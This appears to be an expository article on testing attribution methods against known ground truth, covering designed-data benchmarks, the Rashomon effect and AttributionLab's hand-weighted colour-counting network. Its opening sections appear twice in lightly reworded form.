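# Testing attribution methods on models whose workings are known: from small designed networks to transformers

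## Attribution, ground truth, and why designed data is not enough

An attribution method gives a score to each thing that may have contributed to a particular output of a machine-learning model. Input attribution scores the features of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Component attribution scores internal parts of the model. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) survey both kinds, along with attribution to training examples, and argue that all three share most of their techniques: perturbing something and measuring the effect, taking a derivative, or approximating the complicated model with a linear one.

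People use attribution mainly to find out whether a model works for the right reasons. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that detects cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. If the cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its images, the stamp predicts cancer, and the network may learn to rely on it. A doctor who saw the corner highlighted in an attribution map would know not to trust the network, provided the map is correct.

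An attribution is faithful when it matches what the model uses, whether or not that looks sensible to a person. A map that highlights the tumour when the network relies on the time stamp is plausible but unfaithful. Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained network, so a map can't be scored against it directly. One remedy is a testbed, which consists of a model, a set of inputs and a known correct attribution, called the ground-truth attribution.

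### Parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which gradient descent tunes during training. Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A classifier's final layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

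A convolutional network processes images with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across their input and record how strongly each location responds to each kernel. Each layer produces a stack of maps, one per kernel, which becomes the next layer's input. The last maps usually go into a few fully connected layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which produce the logits.

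A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (A vision transformer splits an image into square patches instead.) A token embedding turns each token into a vector. Each position in the sequence then carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every later part of the network reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Each attention head moves information between positions, using weights it computes to determine how much every position takes from the others. MLPs work on each position separately. After the last layer of heads and MLPs, a final step converts the residual stream into logits.

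### The main families of methods

The input attribution method that needs the least computation is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how much the output would change if the feature changed very slightly. A well-known flaw is that the gradient can be zero for a feature the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is the only input.

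Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline is the neutral value that stands for the absence of the features, for instance a black image. For a network F the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

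Occlusion covers part of the input, say with a grey square, and measures how much the output changes, so it needs no gradients. It fails when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose the output is on whenever at least one of two inputs is on. When both are on, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

SHAP deals with such cases by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. Feature i then receives

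φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, the features arrive in random order, and each gets the average change that its own arrival causes. The two interchangeable inputs above now get ½ each. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets, so SHAP approximates it, most often by regression on a sample of sets.

LIME also switches groups of features on and off. It then fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses the coefficients as the scores. For images, the groups are usually superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour.

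Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks and similar networks. It averages the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, using weights derived from their gradients, to produce a coarse heatmap for the chosen class. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, it splits a neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, so that the total stays constant down to the pixels.

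Attention rollout is an attribution method for transformers. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer, mixes in an identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices from the first layer to the last. The product estimates how much of each input token reaches each final position. The calculation leaves out the MLPs.

Component attribution mostly relies on interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal activation. A researcher might record a head's activation on one input, paste it into a run on another input, and measure how much the output changes. When there are too many components to test one by one, gradients can approximate the effect of each intervention. The aim is often to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a task.

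### Why nobody can simply look

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since importance depends on the definition chosen. For the function x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients splits the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to x₂ if the baseline is (1, 0). But some of the disagreement must be error, and it is hard to distinguish the two kinds with the usual checks.

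Comparison with human judgement only tests whether an attribution is plausible. Another common check removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls. But an image with holes in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. Some researchers retrain the network on the damaged images, but then they are testing a different network. Sundararajan and colleagues said they could think of no empirical test that separated the artefacts of a perturbed image from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Axioms rule out some methods, but a user may still not know whether a method that satisfies them gives the right attributions for a particular network.

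### Two meanings of ground truth

Attributions can be tested against a known answer, or "ground truth", but the term has two meanings in this literature. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish them in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The first is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Testing faithfulness requires the second, because an attribution is faithful when it agrees with the model.

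Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how much an attribution that is true to the model can differ from one that is true to the data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index (BMI). They computed Shapley values in two ways, which differ in how they treat the features outside S, the set of features whose values are known. The interventional version breaks the statistical link between the known features and the missing ones. It gives BMI a score of zero, as it should for a feature that the model never receives. The observational version averages the model's output over cases that share the known values, so it keeps the correlations in the data. It gives BMI a nonzero score because BMI correlates with features that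 the model does use.

Neither version is wrong in itself, and the better one depends on the purpose. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They trained a sparse linear model on this data, and the observational values identified more of the 40 genes than the interventional ones. With a model of loan defaults, they measured how quickly the predicted risk dropped as they moved an applicant's top-ranked features to the average, and the interventional values did far better. A benchmark that scores attributions against the rule behind the data can therefore reward a method for crediting features that the model ignores.

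### Training on designed data

Nevertheless, for years the standard testbed was an ordinary network trained on designed data. In the better examples, researchers took some care to check whether the network used the designed features.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one image collection and pasted them into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A faithful attribution method should give the object's pixels more credit in the first network than in the second, and their first metric is the average difference. Their second metric is how often a pasted object gets less credit in the scene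 network than the scene pixels it covers. For the third, they added a dog-like patch, optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged, and counted how often the attribution in that spot also stayed about the same. They found that some methods were more prone than others to credit unimportant features, and that the ranking of methods changed with the metric.

They claimed to know only relative importance, and they checked it. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object network's rose to 93.1%. The design supports these results because every object appears equally often in every scene. The scene therefore carries no information about the object, and an object network must use the object to be accurate.

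A finer-grained version of the test is less reliable. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks on data in which a dog appeared in one scene class, then in two, and so on up to all ten. The dog should matter most to the network that saw it in only one class, bamboo forest. Removing the dog from the test images lowered that network's accuracy on bamboo forest from 97% to 78%, while the network that had seen dogs in every class dropped only from 95% to 93%. But a network can recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo, however strongly the dog correlates with the label. The drop in accuracy is the evidence that the first network relied on the dog, and Zhou and colleagues object that accuracy may have dropped because the test images were unlike the training images.

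Their own design removes the alternative instead. They start from a natural dataset with two classes and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are pure noise. They then add a visible change, such as a watermark, to the images of one class, so a network that exceeds this bound must be using the change. Because a network may also use the absence of a watermark, they measure the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside the whole region where the change could have appeared, in images with and without it. With r = 0.5 and a near-perfect network, this share should be close to 100%.

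Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, using images altered in one of five ways: blurring, a brightness shift, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. They tested five attribution methods on the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Attention weights in a text network did worse still. The team gave beer reviews random labels, then changed all articles to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

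This improves on trusting the network, and the result for attention is hard to explain away. But the guarantee covers a region, not the individual pixels in it, so a network that detects a watermark may be using only one letter of it. The guarantee also concerns the predicted class, whereas most attribution methods explain a logit. A bird's plumage could raise or lower the logit without changing the predicted class, and a method that gave the plumage some credit would then be correct. The design can expose large failures, but it cannot provide an exact score for each feature.

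### The Rashomon effect

The underlying difficulty is the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman described in statistics in 2001. Many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to designed data. A network that learns to tell squares from circles perfectly may use the whole square, the straight edges or just the corners, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

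Zhang, Li and colleagues support this with a very small experiment. Their dataset had two classes with one image each. The class 0 image showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The class 1 image showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image were relevant to the label by design, so an older kind of benchmark would have counted both as ground truth. The trained network classified both images correctly. The researchers then split each image in two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network still scored 100% on the edge objects but only 50%, the level of chance, on the central ones. From this they concluded that the network had learned to rely on the edge objects and ignored the centre completely.

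"Completely" is a strong word for a test on two images, where 50% means that one was right and one was wrong. The split images are also new to the network, so Zhou and colleagues' objection to Yang and Kim applies here too. I would not infer much from this experiment about how often networks behave this way. But the older practice relies on the assumption that a network with perfect accuracy uses all the designed features, and one counterexample shows that this assumption is unsafe.

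## Attribution, ground truth, and why designed data is not enough

An attribution method scores each thing that may have contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. Input attribution scores features of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Component attribution scores internal parts of the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) surveys both kinds, along with attribution to training examples, and argues that all three share most of their techniques. These techniques are perturbing something and measuring the effect, taking a derivative, and fitting a simple linear model to the original one.

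People use attribution mainly to find out whether a model works for the right reasons. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that detects cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. If the cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its images, the stamp predicts cancer, and the network may learn to rely on it. An attribution map that highlighted the corner would give a doctor reason not to trust the network, if the map is correct.

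An attribution is faithful when it matches what the model uses, whether or not that looks sensible to a person. If a network relies on the time stamp in a scan, an attribution map that highlights the tumour is plausible but unfaithful. Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained network, so a map can't be scored against it directly. One remedy is a testbed, which consists of a model, a set of inputs and a known correct attribution, called the ground-truth attribution.

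### Parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

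A convolutional network processes images with layers that slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across their input and record how strongly each location responds. Each kernel produces one map, and the next layer takes the stack of maps as its input. The last maps usually go into a few fully connected layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which produce the logits.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches instead. A token embedding turns each token into a vector. Each position in the sequence then carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every later part of the network reads from and adds its result to. Each attention head moves information between positions, using weights it computes to determine how much every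 position takes from the others. MLPs work on each position separately. After the last layer of heads and MLPs, a final step converts the residual stream into logits.

### The main families of methods

The input attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how much the output would change if the feature changed very slightly. Its well-known flaw is that it can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it is the only input.

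Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline is the neutral value that stands for the absence of the features, for instance a black image. For a network F the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly the change in the output. In general, the scores of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, using between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

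Occlusion covers part of the input, say with a grey square, and records how much the output changes, so it needs no gradients. It fails when features can substitute for each other. For example, an output may be on whenever at least one of two inputs is on. When both inputs are on, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

SHAP deals with such cases by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. Feature i then receives

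φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, the features arrive in random order, and each gets the average change that its own arrival causes. The two interchangeable inputs above now get ½ each. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets, so SHAP approximates it, most often by regression on a sample of sets.

LIME also switches groups of features on and off. It fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses the coefficients as scores. For images, the groups are usually superpixels, small regions that a segmentation algorithm picks out.

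Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks. It computes a weighted average of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, using weights derived from their gradients, to get a coarse heatmap for the chosen class. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, it splits each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, so the total stays constant down to the pixels.

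Attention rollout is an attribution method for transformers. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer, mixes in an identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the matrices from the first layer to the last. The product estimates how much of each input token reaches each final position. The calculation leaves out the MLPs.

Component attribution mostly relies on interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal activation. A researcher might record a head's activation on one input, paste it into a run on another input, and measure how much the output changes. When there are too many components to test one by one, a gradient can approximate the effect of each intervention. The aim is often to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task.

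### Why attributions are hard to check

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement is legitimate because importance can be defined in different ways. For the function x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients splits the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0), and gives all of it to x₂ if the baseline is (1, 0). But a method can also be wrong about a network, and it is hard to distinguish such errors from legitimate disagreement with the usual checks.

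Comparing attributions with human judgement tests only whether they are plausible. Another common check removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction falls. But an image with parts removed is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. Some researchers retrain the network on the altered images to avoid this problem, but then they are testing a different network. Sundararajan and colleagues said they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between artefacts of perturbing the image, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Axioms rule out some methods, but several methods can each satisfy a reasonable set of axioms and still give different maps for the same network.

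### Two meanings of ground truth

"Ground truth" has two meanings in this literature, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. It can mean the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data, or the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Faithfulness is agreement with the model, so testing it requires ground truth about the model.

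Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how much the two can differ. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values in two ways that treat the features outside the set S differently. The interventional version breaks the statistical link between the known features and the missing ones. It gives BMI a value of zero, which is correct for a feature that the model never receives. The observational version averages the output over cases that share the known values, so it keeps the correlations in the data. It gives BMI credit because BMI correlates with features that the model does use.

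Which version is better depends on the purpose. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They trained a sparse linear model on this data, and the observational values picked out more of the 40 genes than the interventional ones. With a model of loan defaults, they measured how quickly the predicted risk dropped when an applicant's top-ranked features were moved to the average, and the interventional values did far better. A benchmark that scores attributions against the rule behind the data can therefore score a method higher for crediting features that the model ignores.

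### Training on designed data

Even so, for years the standard testbed was designed data and an ordinary network trained on it. In the better examples, researchers took some care to check whether the network used the designed features.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one image collection and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. Ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images per pairing gave 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A faithful method should give the object's pixels more credit in the object network than in the scene network, and the first metric is the average difference. The second is how often, in the scene network, a pasted object gets less credit than the scene pixels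 it covers. For the third, they added a dog-like patch optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged, and measured how often the attribution in that spot also stayed about the same. They found that some methods were more prone than others to credit unimportant features, and that the ranking of methods changed with the metric.

They claimed to know only relative importance, and they checked it. Without the objects, the object network fell from 91.1% accuracy to 9.7%, which is chance, while the scene network rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the scene network fell to 9.8% and the object network rose to 93.1%. The design supports these results because every object appears equally often in every scene. The scene therefore carries no information about the object, so an accurate object network must use the object.

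A finer version of the test is less reliable. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks on data in which a dog appeared in one scene class, then in two, and so on up to all ten. The dog should matter most to the network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests. When they removed the dog from the test images, that network's accuracy on bamboo forest dropped from 97% to 78%, compared with a drop from 95% to 93% for the network trained with dogs in all ten classes. But a network can recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo, however strongly the dog correlates with the label. The drop in accuracy is the evidence that this network relied on the dog, and Zhou and colleagues object that Yang and Kim's test images were unlike the training images, so that difference may have caused the drop.

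Their own design removes the alternative instead. They start from a natural dataset with two classes and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are pure noise. Next they add a visible change, such as a watermark, to the images of one class. A network that beats the bound must be using this change. Because a network may also use the *absence* of a watermark, they take the whole region where the change could have appeared, in images with and without it, and measure the share of the total attribution, in absolute value, that falls inside. With r = 0.5 and a near-perfect network, this share should be close to 100%.

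Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five changes to the images: blurring, a brightness shift, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. On these, the team tested five methods: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. Attention weights in a text network did worse. The team gave beer reviews random labels, changed all articles to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, and trained a network to over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

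This design improves on simply trusting the network, and the result for attention is hard to explain away. But the guarantee covers a region, not the individual pixels in it. A network that detects a watermark may rely on only one letter of it. The guarantee also concerns the predicted class, whereas attribution methods commonly explain a logit. A bird's plumage could change the logit without ever changing the predicted class, and a method that gave the plumage some credit would then be correct. The design can therefore expose large failures but not supply an exact score for each feature.

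### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians call the underlying difficulty the Rashomon effect. Many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information, as Leo Breiman described in 2001. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to designed data. A network that learns to tell squares from circles perfectly may use the whole square, the straight edges or just the corners, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

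They support this with an experiment on a dataset of two images, one per class. The class 0 image showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the class 1 image showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image were relevant to the label by design, so an older kind of benchmark would have counted both as ground truth. The trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues then split each image in two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network still classified both edge objects correctly, but its accuracy on the central objects was 50%, which is chance level. They concluded that it had learned to rely on the edge objects and ignored the centre completely.

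"Completely" is a strong word for a test on two images, where 50% means that one was right and one was wrong. The split images are also new to the network, so Zhou and colleagues' objection to Yang and Kim applies here too. The experiment doesn't show how often networks behave this way, either. But one counterexample is enough to make it unsafe to assume, as the older practice does, that a network with perfect accuracy uses all the designed features.

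A faithful map of this network highlights only the objects at the edge, so it loses marks for missing the centre. It therefore scores below a map that highlights every visible shape, which gets full marks regardless of how the network uses those shapes.

The older practice continues. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, uses filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. It acknowledges that the ground truth for a real dataset depends on what the network happened to learn, but assumes that on the designed dataset the network's decision regions match the shapes. It is reasonable to exclude the background, since it does not predict the class. But this does not show which part of a shape the network uses, and a few pixels in the middle would be enough to tell a filled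 circle from an empty one.

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark built from small unit tests, gives more weight to the Rashomon effect. It argues that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only when combined with a handcrafted model, and it pairs each of its tabular datasets with one. Zhang, Li and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion for images and set a classifier's weights by hand. A person who sets the weights knows which of the many possible solutions the network contains. But the networks people most want to explain are large and get their weights from training, so the next question is whether anyone can fix the workings of such a model in advance, and how large that model can be.

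## AttributionLab: an image classifier with weights set by hand

The main network in *AttributionLab* classifies images by their most common colour. Zhang and colleagues chose a task that a convolutional network can do by counting pixels, and worked out the weights needed to do the counting.

Each image has a uniform dark background (RGB 20, 20, 20) and four patches that don't overlap. Each patch is a triangle, square or circle of random size, with its own colour. Each pixel inside a patch has an even chance of showing the patch's colour or the background. The correct label is the patch colour that covers the most pixels.

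The network has a convolutional part that detects colours, a second convolutional part that counts them, and an MLP that passes the counts on unchanged.

### Detecting a colour with ReLUs

A pixel in RGB format is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. To detect a colour, the network must test whether each number equals a particular value, using only weighted sums and ReLUs. The first building block tests whether x is greater than i:

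G(x; i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For i = 126, both inner terms are zero at x = 126, so the result is 0. At x = 127 they are 1 and 0, which gives 1. At x = 200 they are 74 and 73, which gives 1 again.

A whole number equals N if it is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N. The integer detector is therefore

I(x; N) = ReLU(G(x; N − 1) − G(x; N))

For N = 127, an input of 126 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 127 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 128 gives 1 − 1 = 0.

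The colour detector combines three of these. For the orange with RGB value (255, 127, 0) it is

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I(r; 255) + I(g; 127) + I(b; 0) − 2)

An orange pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If the green value is 128 instead of 127, too small a change to see, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0. The network runs this calculation at every pixel with 1 × 1 kernels and produces one map per colour, with a 1 wherever that colour occurs.

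### Counting the pixels

The second part adds up each map. In the simpler version all kernel weights are 1, and each kernel moves by its own width, so its windows don't overlap. On a 6 × 6 map, a 3 × 3 kernel produces a 2 × 2 map of partial sums, and a 2 × 2 kernel then adds these into one total.

Trained kernels rarely have uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also designed a less regular version. It uses blocks of two layers. The first layer has several kernels, where kernel i has weight wᵢⱼ at position j, and the second layer adds their outputs with weights mᵢ. The block still counts correctly if

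Σᵢ wᵢⱼ mᵢ = 1 for every position j

For example, if there are two kernels and both mᵢ equal 1, a weight of 0.3 at some position in the first kernel requires a weight of 0.7 at the same position in the second. A designer can thus choose most of the weights at random and solve for the rest.

The counts are already the logits, so the MLP at the end doesn't need to change them. Zhang and colleagues included it to keep the conventional architecture.

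AttributionLab also includes a second network, whose MLP performs a nontrivial computation. The network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and returns the remainder after division by 30. If there are 100 white pixels, the first layer of the MLP subtracts multiples of 30 and applies a ReLU, which gives (100, 70, 40, 10, 0). The next layer takes the differences between neighbours, which gives (30, 30, 30, 10, 0). Two further layers use the integer detector to find and remove the 30s, and the last layer adds up what remains, which is 10. This white-pixel counter has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it is tiny compared with a modern network.

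### Imitating unseen data

A trained network may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. The colour classifier as described so far never does, because it ignores every colour it wasn't designed to detect. Zhang and colleagues therefore added redundant channels, which respond only to unexpected colours:

R(r, g, b) = ReLU(1 − Σᵢ Cᵢ(r, g, b))

The sum covers the detectors for all the patch colours and the background. R is 0 if any of them detects the pixel's colour and 1 otherwise. The redundant channels feed into the counting part through random weights, so a pixel of an unknown colour changes the logits arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues call this the Unseen Data Effect.

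One unknown colour is black, (0, 0, 0). It looks almost the same as the background, and it is also the usual baseline for attribution and the usual replacement for deleted pixels. Covering empty background with a black square therefore changes this network's output, even though the square hides nothing the network uses.

### The ground truth

Zhang and colleagues designed the network to have two properties. Sensitivity means that adding any foreground pixel to the background, or removing one, affects the output. Symmetry means that every foreground pixel affects the output equally. They used these properties to derive a ground-truth attribution of +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other patch colours, and 0 for the background. The other colours get −1 because adding their pixels makes the winning colour less probable after the softmax.

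The symmetry is exact for the counts, since one more pixel always adds 1 to the count of its colour, but it does not hold for the probability of the winning colour. Suppose three colours have 300, 298 and 290 pixels and the logits are these raw counts. A small change in a rival's logit affects the winner's probability in proportion to the rival's own probability. The second colour is e⁸ times as probable as the third, so its pixels affect the winner's probability about 3,000 times as much. The rivals' pixels have no effect on the winner's logit. The values of +1 and −1 correctly describe which way each pixel pushes the decision, but they are not the exact effects on either output. This matters little when testing whether a method finds the right pixels, but more when the test penalises a method for giving the pixels unequal scores.

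Half the pixels in a patch are background, so the test is hard for coarse maps. A map that assigns equal attribution to every pixel of the winning patch has a precision of about ½, even though it locates the patch correctly.

### The faithfulness test

To score an attribution map, Zhang and colleagues first divide the positive scores by the largest positive score, and the negative ones by the size of the largest negative score. All scores then lie between −1 and 1. With aⱼ for the score of pixel j and gⱼ for its ground truth, soft precision and recall are

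precision = Σⱼ |aⱼ gⱼ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

recall = Σⱼ |aⱼ gⱼ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ|

Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the share of the ground truth that the map recovers, and it is low when a map gives most relevant pixels much less than its highest score. Suppose four pixels are equally relevant, and a map gives them 10, 1, 1 and 1 and all other pixels 0. Dividing by the highest score gives normalised scores of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Precision is then 1, but recall is only 1.3/4, or about 0.33. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.49.

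Zhang and colleagues calculate these scores separately for positive and negative attribution, and once more for the whole map without regard to sign.

AttributionLab defines the faithfulness test for a class of models. A method fails if its F1 score falls below a chosen threshold on even one model in the class, so to pass, it would have to reach the threshold on every model.

### How the attribution methods did

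DeepSHAP quickly approximates Shapley values for neural networks by passing differences from a baseline backwards through the layers. It located the foreground pixels well when Zhang and colleagues ignored the sign of its attributions, but it often confused positive with negative contributions. They suggest using it to find relevant features without regard to sign. However, some of the sign errors may come from the black baseline they used, which is the wrong one for this network.

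LIME depended heavily on how the image was divided into superpixels. The two standard segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb, gave noticeably different results. The maps became much more faithful when Zhang and colleagues used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained segmentation network, in the 2024 revision of the paper. LIME gives all pixels in a superpixel the same score, so it can only be as precise as the segmentation, and its user in effect has to know in advance which pixels belong together.

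Zhang and colleagues found that integrated gradients had much higher precision with the true background colour as the baseline than with the usual black. Much of this improvement follows from the formula, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its distance from the baseline. With the true baseline, every background pixel has a distance of zero and gets no attribution, whatever its gradient. Only foreground pixels can receive attribution, and all of them are relevant, so precision is perfect by construction if sign is ignored. With a black baseline, each background pixel moves from an unknown colour to a known one and switches off the redundant channels on the way, which explains why integrated gradients gave the background random positive and negative scores.

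The true baseline is known here because the designers chose it. In a language model, it is unclear what should count as a baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

Occlusion also became more precise with the background colour, but it was still far from ideal. It covered 5 × 5 windows, and in a speckled patch a window that size usually hides both foreground and background pixels, so both receive credit. A smaller window would suit this task better, but choosing one requires knowing things about the network that users usually don't.

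Grad-CAM recovered most of the pixels of the winning colour, but its heatmap was blurred because it was enlarged from a low-resolution layer, and it missed all the negative contributions. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which restricts how much information an internal layer passes on, also found the winning colour but can't produce negative scores. Zhang and colleagues count the lack of negative scores as a limitation of both methods. Grad-CAM, though, was explaining the winner's logit, which doesn't depend on the rival colours, so zero is the correct score for a rival's pixel when explaining that logit.

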